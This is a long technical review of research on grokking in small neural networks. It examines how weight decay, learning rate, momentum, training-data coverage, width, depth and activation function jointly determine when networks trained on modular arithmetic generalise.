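The first laboratory finds that raising weight decay turns memorisation into grokking, while the second finds that it makes no difference to the outcome. Similarly, the learning rate appears to determine whether the network groks at the lower weight decay but not at the higher one. This is the "either suffices" pattern, in which changing either setting alone is enough to produce grokking.

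The laboratories should nearly agree at the upper end of the sweep, where both will see grokking disappear as λ approaches 0.0007, because the ceiling on the feature's growth doesn't depend on η. "Critical weight decay" can therefore refer to either a lower threshold, which depends on the combination of network, learning rate and budget, or an upper one, which depends much more on the network and its data. An experimenter who reports a single value should say which threshold it is, and the lower one is more useful when reported as a decay time.

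### Momentum and the form of weight decay

Decay time needs a correction when the optimiser uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With momentum β, a push that first moves a weight by one unit moves it a further β at the next update, β² at the one after that, and so on. The total movement is 1/(1 − β) units, which is ten for the common value β = 0.9.

Whether this multiplies weight decay depends on where the decay enters. Coupled decay is part of the gradient, so momentum carries it forward too. Decoupled decay acts directly on the weight, and each pull counts once. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* works out the exact rates for a linear model. Writing c for the decay time that a network needs, the approximate results for weak decay are:

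| Optimiser | Shrinkage per update | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum, either form | ηλ | c/(ηλ) |
| Momentum, coupled decay | ηλ/(1 − β) | c(1 − β)/(ηλ) |
| Momentum, decoupled decay | ηλ | c/(ηλ) |

In a simulation with β = 0.95, the slow part of the weights shrank by 0.00208 per update with coupled decay and by 0.00010 with decoupled decay. The ratio is 20.8, compared with 20 from the approximation, and the exact formulas account for the difference.

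Two runs with the same η, λ and β can differ twentyfold in how much decay they undergo if one uses coupled decay and the other decoupled. Grokking may therefore disappear after a switch from coupled to decoupled decay only because the new run was too short. The effect of adding momentum is similarly hard to interpret, because momentum speeds up both fitting and decay under coupled decay, much as a higher learning rate would, but speeds up only fitting under decoupled decay. Loshchilov and Hutter's original formulation of decoupled decay leaves η out of the decay term, so each update shrinks the weights by a fraction λ regardless of the learning rate.

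The same paper tests the coupled formula on a neural network that learns addition modulo 17. The test covers all 27 combinations of three learning rates (η), three weight decays (λ) and three values of momentum (β), with one seed. Among the runs that reached 90% held-out accuracy, the time to get there rose almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01. The paper confirms the difference between coupled and decoupled decay only in the linear model, not in the neural network, and its proofs don't cover Adam or AdamW.

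The required decay time c also varies between experiments. In the main run of the modulo-17 experiment, with momentum of 0.9, the network reached 90% held-out accuracy after a corrected decay time of 6.3, compared with 2.3 for the example from the grid of Pracher and colleagues. Part of the gap probably comes from the starting weights, which were five times the standard size in the modulo-17 run. If those weights have to shrink to a fixed level, the extra factor of five adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to the decay time. The two experiments also differed in modulus, share of training data and activation function.

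### The same timing without new features

The same timescale can apply to a model that learns no features, such as ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features while penalising large weights. If the model has more weights than training examples, some changes to the weights leave every training prediction unchanged. Fitting the data doesn't alter the weights along those directions, so their random initial values remain after the model has fitted its examples. These values can spoil predictions on new inputs until weight decay removes them, at a rate of ηλ per update.

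The linear model in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* has 60 weights and trains on 8 examples, which determine 8 independent directions. Another 12 directions have no effect on the training predictions but change the predictions for new inputs. The remaining 40 have no effect on any prediction. Training error falls within a few hundred updates, but the error on new inputs falls only as the weights' components along the 12 directions shrink. Over 36 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum, the measured times were within 2.2% of the formula's predictions, which used no fitted parameters. Pracher and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof by Mingyue Xu, Gal Vardi and Itay Safran that ridge regression trained by gradient descent can fit its training data early and generalise much later.

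Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that timing in proportion to 1/(ηλ) can't establish that feature learning caused the delay. Most of their map can't establish it either, because the stability limit and the fitting cutoff both come from formulas that apply to a fixed kernel. Only the growth cutoff depends on a feature having to become stronger, and the evidence for its position is thin because the fit put it at λ = 0.00070, exactly where the range of fitted points ended.

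The evidence for feature learning has to come from other measurements. In a network that learned addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues found that periodic structure in the kernel sharpened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, though training accuracy was flat for much of that time. The weight-decay clock paper reports similar evidence against its own linear picture. It identified the hidden directions of its modulo-17 network at update 2,000 and tracked them. The component along those directions shrank several times more slowly than the excess test error did. This suggests that the relevant directions had turned during training, as they would if the features were changing.

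Pracher and colleagues also intervened in the kernel directly. They trained 40 pairs of networks, giving both networks in a pair the same starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 updates, they penalized one network in each pair for differences between its kernel and that of an already trained network. After that, both networks trained identically. The penalized networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. At the same η and λ, this corresponds to a decay time of 1.4 instead of 2.1.

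This is good evidence that the early state of the kernel affects the delay, but weaker evidence for their particular equation, because the penalty acted on many Fourier patterns at once and could have changed the weights in other helpful ways. The linear account also allows for a shorter delay if an intervention shrinks the hidden component. But an account with a fixed kernel can't describe the kernel changes both papers observed. Most plausibly, weight decay sets the pace in both kinds of model, and feature learning happens at that pace in these neural networks.

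### The boundary that did not move

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Yongzhong Xu, February 2026) seems to contradict all this. Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97 at six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, with three seeds per combination, for a total of 108 runs. The networks grokked four of the operations, including addition and multiplication, at every learning rate, but never grokked a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Xu concluded that the boundary between grokking and not grokking is "invariant to learning rate".

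This boundary separates operations. Every run used a weight decay of 1.0, so the sweep couldn't reveal a boundary between weight decays or show whether one moves. It could have crossed only two of the four limits described above: too little time for weight decay to act at low learning rates, and instability at high ones.

Xu's reported times fit the decay-time law fairly well. At the lowest learning rate, the networks that grokked took an average of about 136,000 updates, which is a decay time of 4.1. At the highest, they took about 200 updates, a decay time of 2.0. The required decay time changed by only a factor of about 2 while the learning rate changed by a factor of more than 300.

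The slow runs still counted as grokking because Xu allows up to 200,000 updates, which gives a decay time of 6.0 at the lowest learning rate, slightly more than they needed. With the same limit and a learning rate of 0.00001, a run would stop at a decay time of 2.0 and would probably count as memorisation. Lowering weight decay to 0.1 would have a similar effect at learning rates Xu did test. The lowest two would reach decay times of only 0.6 and 2.0, while the third would still reach 6.0, so the boundary between memorisation and grokking would appear to depend on the learning rate.

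Xu's slower setup supports this reading. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and weight decay of 0.1, networks took about 570,000 updates to grok addition, a decay time of 2.85. In the standard setup, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1.0, they took about 2,900 updates, a decay time of 2.9. Such a close match is surprising, because the slower networks also had a third layer and a different Adam setting. If training had stopped at 200,000 updates, the slower networks would have appeared only to memorise.

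Sweeping the learning rate alone, however, is a weak test of the decay-time law. Halving the learning rate η roughly doubles the number of updates that almost any gradual process needs, whether or not weight decay drives it. In the toy theory of Liu and colleagues, for example, the embedding has no weight decay, yet it still takes time proportional to 1/η to become organised. Testing the law's dependence on weight decay requires changing λ.

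Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, did this with the learning rate fixed at 0.001. The transformers learned either two operations at once (addition and multiplication) or three (with a² + b² as well). The training limit ranged from 30,000 updates at the strongest weight decay to 250,000 at the weakest. The decay times below are the average grokking times for addition, over three seeds, multiplied by ηλ.

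| λ | Updates, two operations | Decay time | Updates, three operations | Decay time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 | 21,133 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 | 26,267 | 13.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 | 54,467 | 16.3 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 | 82,167 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 | 179,867 | 18.0 |

For two operations, the required decay time stays between 8.1 and 9.8 while weight decay varies by a factor of five. It rises to 13.3 at λ = 1.0, where doubling the decay saved only 18% of the updates, not the half the law predicts. Three operations follow the same pattern with more variation. The law works as a rough rule for AdamW, which neither theory covers, but it underestimates the updates needed at the strongest decay.

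Xu interprets the same numbers differently, as a fast regime at λ = 0.5 and above and a slow one at 0.3 and below, with a possible critical value near 0.3. The grokking times don't show a break there. Under the decay-time law, going from 0.5 to 0.3 should lengthen training by a factor of 1.67, and with two operations the factor was 1.75. The times depart more clearly from the law between 0.5 and 1.0. Xu also measured the curvature of the loss, which did change abruptly near 0.3, so there may be a real transition in some other property. If every run had stopped at 30,000 updates, though, the runs at λ = 0.2 and 0.1 would have looked like memorisation, and the critical value would have seemed much more convincing.

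Without weight decay, none of these networks grokked within budgets of 50,000 to 250,000 updates. The decay-time law predicts this, since decay time does not advance when λ = 0. But the law can't fully explain grokking, because the division run of Power and colleagues eventually generalised without decay. That run was up to 20 times as long, and its loss and optimiser did not meet the assumptions of the spectral theory.

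Too little decay time also can't explain why two operations failed at all six learning rates. At the highest rate, the full budget of 200,000 updates gives a decay time of 2,000, about a thousand times what the successful operations needed. The networks that failed trained on half of the table, like the others, and their held-out accuracy never passed 78%. The amount of data each operation requires is an obvious candidate for the cause.

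## How do the amount of training data and the width of the network change what weight decay does?

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues repeated their addition experiment with other moduli, training on 30% of the pairs each time, and found that the effect of weight decay depended on the modulus. With modulus 53, the networks never generalised at a weight decay of 1, the value in their main experiment, but grokked at 5. With modulus 401, the network generalised without delay at all six values they tried, from 0.3 to 8.

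| Modulus | Training examples (30%) | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 843 | 1 | Never generalised |
| 53 | 843 | 5 | Grokked |
| 113 | 3,831 | 1 | Grokked |
| 401 | 48,240 | 0.3 to 8 | Generalised without a delay |

An experimenter who used only modulus 53 would conclude that weight decay decides whether a network groks, while one who used only modulus 401 would conclude that it makes no difference. Nanda and colleagues suspected that the number of training examples explained the difference. A network can memorise the 843 answers for modulus 53 with small weights, so they thought only strong decay would make the general solution the better option. With 48,240 answers to memorise for modulus 401, they thought the general solution would be better from the start.

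They also directly varied the fraction of pairs used for training. Modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1, networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs hadn't grokked after 40,000 updates. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, more slowly with less data, and those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately. Modulo 401, networks trained on 5% or 10% memorised the training pairs, and those trained on 20% generalised immediately.

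The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because 10% of the pairs modulo 401 is about 16,080 examples, four times as many as the network needed modulo 113. A larger modulus also gives the network more answers to tell apart, so changing the modulus changes the task as well as the amount of data, even if the fraction stays the same.

### When memorising costs more than computing

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed a testable theory about the size of the weights needed for memorising. They compare a circuit that memorises with one that computes the general solution. Both can fit the training set, but they may need weights of different sizes to produce the same output scores. The more efficient circuit is the one that needs smaller weights.

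An extra training example costs the general circuit nothing, because it already gives the right answer. The memorising circuit has to store the new answer, which takes larger weights. Write P_gen for the overall size of the weights in the general circuit (the square root of the sum of their squares) and P_mem(n) for the memorising circuit with n training examples. If the two circuits produce equal scores on the training set, weight decay is the only thing that separates them, and the difference in their total loss is

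(λ/2) · [P_mem(n)² − P_gen²]

With very few examples, the bracket is negative, and the memorising circuit needs a smaller weight norm than the general one to produce the same outputs. The bracket grows with n and passes zero at the critical dataset size. Above that size, training can lower the loss by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the general one. Grokking also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn, since otherwise generalisation would not be delayed. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables of adjustable strength. Increasing the weight norm that the general table needed prevented generalisation, and making both tables equally fast to learn removed the delay.

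Because the weight decay λ multiplies the whole bracket in the formula, it can't change the sign. The theory therefore predicts the same critical size at every weight decay above zero, although stronger decay may get the network to its final state sooner.

This cancellation assumes that the same circuit needs smaller weights at every output scale. Stronger decay makes a network settle on smaller outputs, so it would favour the general circuit if memorising needed smaller weights than computing at large outputs but larger weights at small ones. The simulation rules this out by making output grow with weight size in the same way for both circuits.

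### Does weight decay move the critical size?

Varma and colleagues first measured how large the weights had to be to produce a given output score, separately for memorisation and for the general solution. They used one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. To measure memorisation alone, they trained on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. For the general solution, they used large training sets and kept the networks whose output scores were at least 95% Fourier. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights for the same score, but the general ones did not. However, the size needed varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than the general ones.

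To test the prediction directly, they trained a network on all 12,769 pairs until it had the general solution, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset is below the critical size, memorising now takes smaller weights than the general solution, and the network should lose its ability to answer the other questions. They call this loss ungrokking. Accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different weight decays almost coincided. In nine other tasks, with 100,000 further updates, the subset size at which accuracy dropped did not depend on weight decay in most cases.

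This is good evidence that weight decay doesn't shift the critical size for a network that already has the general solution. But a fresh network has to find that solution first. In the same paper, ungrokking left networks with about 70% accuracy at 800 to 1,000 training examples, while a freshly trained network ended at about 70% with around 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

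Freshly initialised networks also generalise extremely slowly when the training set is near the critical size. One run on 1,532 examples, or 12% of the pairs, reached about 55% held-out accuracy after 8 million updates, stayed there for 10 million more and then rose to 100%. At the paper's default settings of η = 0.001 and λ = 1, those 18 million updates correspond to a decay time of about 18,000. The main network of Nanda and colleagues had almost the same design and the same η and λ, but it trained on 30% of the pairs and finished its clean-up at a decay time of 14. Reducing the data from 30% to 12% raised the required decay time more than a thousandfold. At the 40,000-update limit, the 12% run would have counted as memorisation.

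Whether data and weight decay interact therefore depends on when the experimenter measures the outcome. If the theory is right, at convergence the amount of data determines which solution the network reaches, and the strength of weight decay doesn't matter. After a fixed number of updates, the two interact strongly, because a network trained on less data needs more decay time, and weaker decay gives it less in the same number of updates.

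The modulus-53 result has two possible explanations. Nanda and colleagues thought that a weight decay of 1 was too weak to make the general solution preferable, which contradicts the theory of Varma and colleagues. But the failed runs may instead have had too little total decay, since the networks with a weight decay of 5 underwent five times as much per update. If the failed runs lasted 40,000 updates, as the main run did, they reached a decay time of 40, compared with up to 200 for the others. Training the failed networks for 200,000 updates would help to tell the explanations apart. If they still failed, the strength of decay would matter in itself.

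### When some of the labels are wrong

λ cancels only if both solutions also fit the training data equally well. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, broke that condition by replacing some training labels with random ones. Their basic network had one hidden layer of 500 units that squared their inputs, and it trained on addition modulo 97 for 2,000 updates. For each weight decay, they mapped the outcome over 17 data fractions and 19 levels of label corruption. The table gives their examples for training on half of all pairs with 35% of the labels wrong.

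| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Learns addition and memorises the wrong answers too |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Memorises only some of the wrong answers |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Gives the true sums and ignores the wrong labels |
| 20 | Ends at chance | Reaches 100%, then falls to chance | Learns addition, then loses it as its weights collapse |

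In this setting the general solution disagrees with the label of every corrupted example, so a network can lower its training error by memorising those examples. Doing so lowers the total loss only if the reduction in error exceeds λ/2 times the increase in squared weights. The strength of decay, λ, therefore affects the final network as well as the time needed to reach it. Held-out accuracy alone would show no difference between weight decays of 0, 5 and 15.

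Doshi and colleagues also report that stronger decay moved the border of the memorisation region towards smaller data fractions. This appears to contradict the ungrokking result, but the two experiments differ. The maps include a weight decay of zero, to which the prediction doesn't apply, and most of each map uses wrong labels. The runs were also short. They lasted 100 decay times or more, but Varma's network needed far more than that near its critical size. The border could therefore move because stronger decay speeds up grokking, even if the critical size stays fixed.

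### Which pairs are in the training set

The fraction of pairs used for training doesn't fully describe the training data either. In the usual random split, if the network trains on half of the pairs, half of the held-out questions appear in the training set with their numbers swapped. A network that memorised its examples and learned only that order doesn't matter could therefore answer those questions without learning to add.

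*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* tests a symmetric split, which always puts (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side, so no held-out question has a swapped copy in the training set. The training half still contains 4,705 of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97. The two-layer transformer grokked with the random split, but with the symmetric split it didn't grok in any of ten runs with different seeds and splits. Held-out accuracy stayed low in those runs, although weak Fourier structure still appeared.

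The paper then reduces the share of swapped pairs that stay together. Grokking returned gradually as this share fell. It was still incomplete at 70% and became clear only at 60%. A random split keeps about half of the pairs together.

The paper explains this by the fraction of unordered pairs that the network sees in at least one order. For a random split with training fraction D, this fraction is about 2D − D², since a pair is missing only if both orders are held out. At D = 0.5 it is about 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the symmetric split.

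| Split | Training fraction | Coverage | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 0.75 | Yes |
| Random | 45% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Random | 40% | 0.64 | Incomplete |
| 60% of swapped pairs together | 50% | 0.68 | Yes |
| 70% of swapped pairs together | 50% | 0.65 | Incomplete |
| All swapped pairs together | 50% | 0.50 | No |

These results track coverage much more closely than they track the training fraction. In both series, grokking becomes complete at a coverage between about 0.64 and 0.70. (For the 60% split, a direct count gives 0.70 instead of the reported 0.68, which doesn't affect the comparison.) In terms of coverage, the symmetric split is equivalent to cutting a random training set from 50% to about 30% of the pairs. It may therefore have prevented grokking just by leaving the network short of data. If so, a network trained on a symmetric split with about 70% of the pairs should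 grok.

All of these runs used zero weight decay, and their only explicit regularisation was 10% dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. The experiment varied the split at only one weight decay, so we can't tell whether more decay would have restored grokking. There is some reason to expect it would, because the main network of Nanda and colleagues, with a weight decay of 1, grokked on a random 30% of the pairs modulo 113, a coverage of only 0.51. The networks also differed in modulus and depth, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that grokking modular addition doesn't always require a coverage of 0.64.

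### Maps with more and more pairs

The same paper includes maps of learning rate and weight decay for datasets of different sizes. The operation is x^y modulo 1997, where x and y each run from 0 to n − 1, and n increases from 97 to 1,997. Half of the pairs are always used for training, so the training set grows from under 5,000 examples to about 2 million. Every run for a given dataset starts from the same weights.

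At n = 97, many combinations of learning rate and weight decay ended in memorisation without generalisation. These became rarer as n increased, and none in the sweep remained at the largest size, while comprehension appeared and became more common. The pattern matches the modulus-401 experiment and appears at many learning rates.

None of these maps contained any grokking. When the modulus was 997 instead of 1997, grokking appeared at n = 197, 397 and 597, but not at 97 or 797. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* interprets this to mean that grokking requires enough data to learn the task, but not so much that the network can't memorise it. A harder task may need more data than the network can memorise, which leaves no range for grokking.

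That interpretation is plausible, but the number of updates changed along with the amount of data. The batch sizes and epoch counts imply that the runs at n = 97 lasted 150,000 updates and those at n = 1,997 only about 62,000. Longer training doesn't explain why memorisation disappeared, since the largest datasets had the shortest runs. But the shorter runs could account for some of the confusion that spread across the maps at large n, and so could the rule of labelling some cells without running them.

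### Ten times as many units

Doshi and colleagues repeated their maps with 5,000 hidden units instead of 500. With squaring units, the wider network generalised slightly worse. Without weight decay, the region where it learned addition while memorising the wrong labels shrank, and the region where it corrected some of those labels disappeared. They attribute this to the wider network's greater capacity to memorise.

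With ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and set negative ones to zero, the wider network did much better. Many runs ended in confusion at 500 units, but the confusion region had largely vanished at 5,000. Doshi and colleagues again attribute the change to capacity. In these maps, a network can fail to fit its training set because it can't store enough random labels, and more units let it store more.

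Extra capacity thus seems to help the ReLU network, which was failing to fit, and to hurt the squaring network, which could already memorise. If both effects are real, width and activation function have a crossover interaction, and whether wider networks grok better depends on the type of unit. The evidence that width hurts the squaring network is weak, because that network got only marginally worse, but there is much stronger evidence that width helps the ReLU network more.

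Width also helps the general solution directly. In the hand-written version for squaring units, each unit produces the wanted cosine plus several unwanted ones with random phases. The unwanted terms cancel on average, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N units. Modulus 97 has 49 frequencies, counting the constant, so there are about 10 units per frequency at width 500 and about 100 at width 5,000, which makes the remaining error about 3.2 times smaller. Trained networks seem to use some of the extra units. When Doshi and colleagues removed the least periodic units from networks of 500 to 10,000 units, wider networks needed more units to keep generalising, but the number needed grew more slowly than the width.

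*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* reports the opposite effect of size in transformers that learned addition modulo 97. Comprehension was common in the smallest network and rare in the largest. But each step up in size doubled the number of layers and attention heads and the length of the token vectors, so the result can't be attributed to width.

### Model size and attention heads

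Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, varied weight decay and model size together. The three transformers had 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters and learned arithmetic modulo 97 from half of the pairs, all with η = 0.001. Weak decay led to memorisation, stronger decay to grokking, and a weight decay of 10 to a collapse in which all the attention heads behaved identically. (An attention head is a component that controls how much information each token takes from the others.)

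Verma used 210 runs to estimate the border between memorisation and grokking for the smallest model at λ = 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). The estimates for the small and medium models had overlapping intervals, although one model is 23 times the size of the other. The learning rate and training limit were matched, so this overlap agrees with the decay-time law if both models need a similar amount of decay. The border should fall for both models with longer training, like the lower threshold in the grid of Pracher and colleagues.

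The grokking times roughly fit the same law. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2, the average grokking time fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. With batches of 512 examples, one epoch is 9 or 10 updates, so the decay times are about 1.0 and 1.6. The 20-fold increase in weight decay shortened grokking by less than the law predicts, as did increases at the strong end of Xu's multi-task sweep.

The comparison between model sizes has the same limitation as the previous comparison. The small model has 4 layers and token vectors of 128 numbers, while the medium one has 6 layers and vectors of 512. Both have 8 heads, so we can't infer anything about the effect of the number of heads from their similar borders.

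In a separate experiment, Verma kept the vector length fixed, varied the heads, and measured how differently they distributed their attention after grokking. This difference grew with the size of each head up to 16 numbers, then levelled off. With about 2 numbers per head, it was close to the difference in networks trained on random labels.

Adding heads at a fixed vector length makes each head smaller. A vector of 128 numbers gives 8 heads 16 numbers each, but 64 heads only 2 each. The number of heads, head size and vector length are tied together, so an experimenter can't change only one of them. Verma found that head size is the important variable for how differently the heads behave, but that is a separate question from whether the network groks.

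### What else has to change with width

"Change only the width" is ambiguous even for a network with a single hidden layer, because the experimenter must also choose starting weights for the new units. Doshi and colleagues draw them from a bell curve whose spread shrinks with the width N as (16N)^(−1/3). A common alternative sets the spread to √(2/m), where m is the number of inputs to the unit. For modulus 97, each hidden unit has 194 inputs (two numbers with 97 possible values each), so this rule gives the first layer the same spread at every width.

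The difference matters because the weights of the hand-written solution also shrink as the network gets wider. The table compares their typical size with that of the starting weights under each rule.

| Typical size of a weight | 500 units | 5,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written solution | 0.112 | 0.052 |
| Start, rule of Doshi and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Start, common rule, first layer | 0.102 | 0.102 |

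The first rule starts the network at 45% of the solution's size at either width. The second starts it slightly below the solution's size with 500 units and at almost twice the solution's size with 5,000. Weight decay then has to remove about half of each first-layer weight in the wider network, which takes a decay time of about 0.7. Trained networks may not end up with exactly these weights, but the example shows how the choice of initialisation can make width appear to affect grokking time.

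Similarly, a learning rate that is stable at 500 hidden units may be too large at 5,000. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η per update, whatever the size of its gradient. An output score adds up contributions from all the hidden units, so with ten times as many units, an update can change the score by up to ten times as much if the units' activity stays the same size.

Dividing the learning rate η by ten fixes this, but it also slows weight decay tenfold. Multiplying λ by ten restores the decay rate but makes the weights that training can sustain ten times smaller. Under AdamW, a weight is equivalent to 1/λ times a running average of the recent Adam steps, and the average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) updates. The two changes together leave the length of the average the same but make the factor 1/λ ten times smaller. Verma cites a 2024 analysis by Wang and Aitchison that uses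 this equivalence to derive rules for scaling weight decay with model and dataset size.

| When the width rises tenfold | Possible change in a score per update | Decay time for the same number of updates | Largest weights AdamW can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep η and λ | Up to ten times larger | Same | Same |
| Divide η by 10, keep λ | About the same | One tenth | Same |
| Divide η by 10, multiply λ by 10 | About the same | Same | One tenth |

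Each row is a reasonable way to study width "with everything else fixed", but the rows fix different things. Under the second, wide networks could appear to memorise only because they had undergone too little decay. Doshi and colleagues used the first, with a learning rate of 0.01 at both widths, so the large gain they found for ReLU networks might be bigger or smaller under the other two.

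## Can a one-factor comparison blame depth or architecture for an effect of weight decay?

A one-factor comparison can make an effect of weight decay look like an effect of depth or architecture. One study contains both misleading comparisons of this kind and many of the runs needed to correct them. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 97, varying depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay in turn. Every run used the same 1,882 training examples, 20% of the ordered pairs. They measured delay as the number of updates between training accuracy reaching 99% and held-out accuracy reaching 99%. Most runs stopped at 400,000 updates.

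Most of Manir and Rupa's networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers without attention. These MLPs add the embeddings of the two numbers before the first layer, so a + b and b + a give the same input. About 20% of the held-out questions have a swapped copy in the training set, and an MLP of this kind can answer those from memory. This explains why held-out accuracy in their example run was 19.9% before grokking. Manir and Rupa describe that as near chance, but chance is about 1%.

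### The four-layer networks that failed

The depth experiment used a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.002 and five seeds per network.

| Depth | Width | Additions | Fitted the training set | Grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | None | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 256 | None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 512 | Residual links, layer normalisation, gradient clipping | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Residual links add a layer's input to its output, layer normalisation rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size, and clipping caps the size of the gradient. Manir and Rupa concluded that deeper networks need this kind of stabilisation. They suggested that the four-layer networks were stuck in a memorised solution, but those networks never reached 99% training accuracy, so they hadn't finished memorising. Later in the paper, though, they say a four-layer network with the same settings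 failed because weight decay was too strong for it to fit the training set.

Manir and Rupa also trained four-layer MLPs with a width of 512, a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005. All five grokked, after an average delay of 45,600 updates. These networks almost certainly had no residual links. If they had, the result would still support the paper's conclusion. Manir and Rupa describe only the depth-8 network as residual, and the starting weights they report fit a plain network. With PyTorch's default initialisation, which they used, a plain four-layer network of this width has a root-mean-square weight of 0.209, exactly the value they report. Four residual blocks like those in the depth-8 network would give about 0.155.

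A plain four-layer network can therefore grok. The first two networks in the original comparison differ only in depth, so they show only that going from two layers to four stopped the network from fitting at that width, learning rate and weight decay. Weight decay may have caused this by weakening the signal at every layer. If decay holds each layer's weights at 80% of the size they need, two hidden layers and an output layer pass on 0.8³, or 51%, of the signal. With four hidden layers, that falls to 0.8⁵, or 33%. Manir and Rupa didn't test this explanation.

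The depth-8 result is harder to interpret because that network differed from the four-layer one in depth, width, normalisation, residual links and clipping. There was no plain eight-layer network or residual four-layer network for comparison. Layer normalisation could have protected the eight-layer network from weight decay by restoring the size of the signal, but any of the other changes might have helped too.

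Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) handled a similar problem more carefully in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*. Their fast transformer keeps its internal vectors at length one, has a modified output layer, starts with Fourier features and uses no weight decay. It grokked addition modulo 113 in all ten one-layer runs but in none with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, while ordinary transformers with a weight decay of 1 still grokked in some runs. They don't blame the fixed vector length for the failures, because the two setups differed in several other ways.

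Too little weight decay can also make a network seem unable to learn a task. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on a harder arithmetic task. It failed with all ten seeds, but stronger weight decay produced grokking.

### Which change rescued them?

The successful four-layer networks had twice the width, three times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay of the failed ones. Two values for each of these three settings make eight combinations. Manir and Rupa ran three of them with the same activation function, one as part of a separate sweep over weight decay.

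| Width | Learning rate | Weight decay | Fitted | Grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Doubling the width and tripling the learning rate didn't rescue the network while weight decay stayed at 0.002. The last two rows differ only in weight decay, so lowering it rescued the network at that width and learning rate. They don't show whether lowering weight decay alone would have rescued the original network. Testing that would take a run with a width of 256, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005.

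The total amount of decay can't explain the rescue. The product ηλ was 0.000020 in the failed setup and 0.000015 in the successful one, so the weights decayed at nearly the same rate in both. This agrees with the theory of Pracher and colleagues, in which the fitting cutoff depends on λ alone. The agreement is only qualitative, because their theory assumes a different loss and no momentum.

The full sweep also has a boundary at the other end. The decay times below cover the delay and include the tenfold correction for momentum of 0.9 with coupled decay.

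| Weight decay | Grokked | Mean delay (updates) | Decay time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | None by 400,000 | Only 1.2 by the end |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 5.8 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 6.8 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 7.6 |
| 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 each | Never fitted | Not applicable |

Manir and Rupa call the range of weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.001 a narrow "Goldilocks" zone. The upper edge reflects a real failure to fit, at least within the 60,000 updates they allowed for it. The lower edge mostly reflects how long they trained the networks. The delay grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so the two networks that failed at 0.00005 may have needed only slightly longer training.

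### When GELU beats ReLU

The successful and failed four-layer networks both used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Manir and Rupa also tried ReLU and tanh, an S-shaped function, at both combinations of settings. They attribute the change in ranking to an interaction between activation function and weight decay.

| Activation | Width 256, η = 0.01, λ = 0.002 | Width 512, η = 0.03, λ = 0.0005 |
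|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 grokked | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 |
| tanh | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 |

An experimenter who saw only the first column would conclude that GELU prevents grokking, while one who saw only the second would recommend it as 4.3 times faster than ReLU. The decay sweep ties GELU's failure to λ, but Manir and Rupa ran no such sweep for the other two activation functions, so width or learning rate could explain part of the change in those two.

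The evidence for a crossover, a true reversal of the ranking, is also weaker than the table suggests. GELU's change from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 is convincing, but ReLU's lead in the first column could be chance. If two of the ten GELU and ReLU runs in that column had succeeded at random, both would have been ReLU runs 22% of the time.

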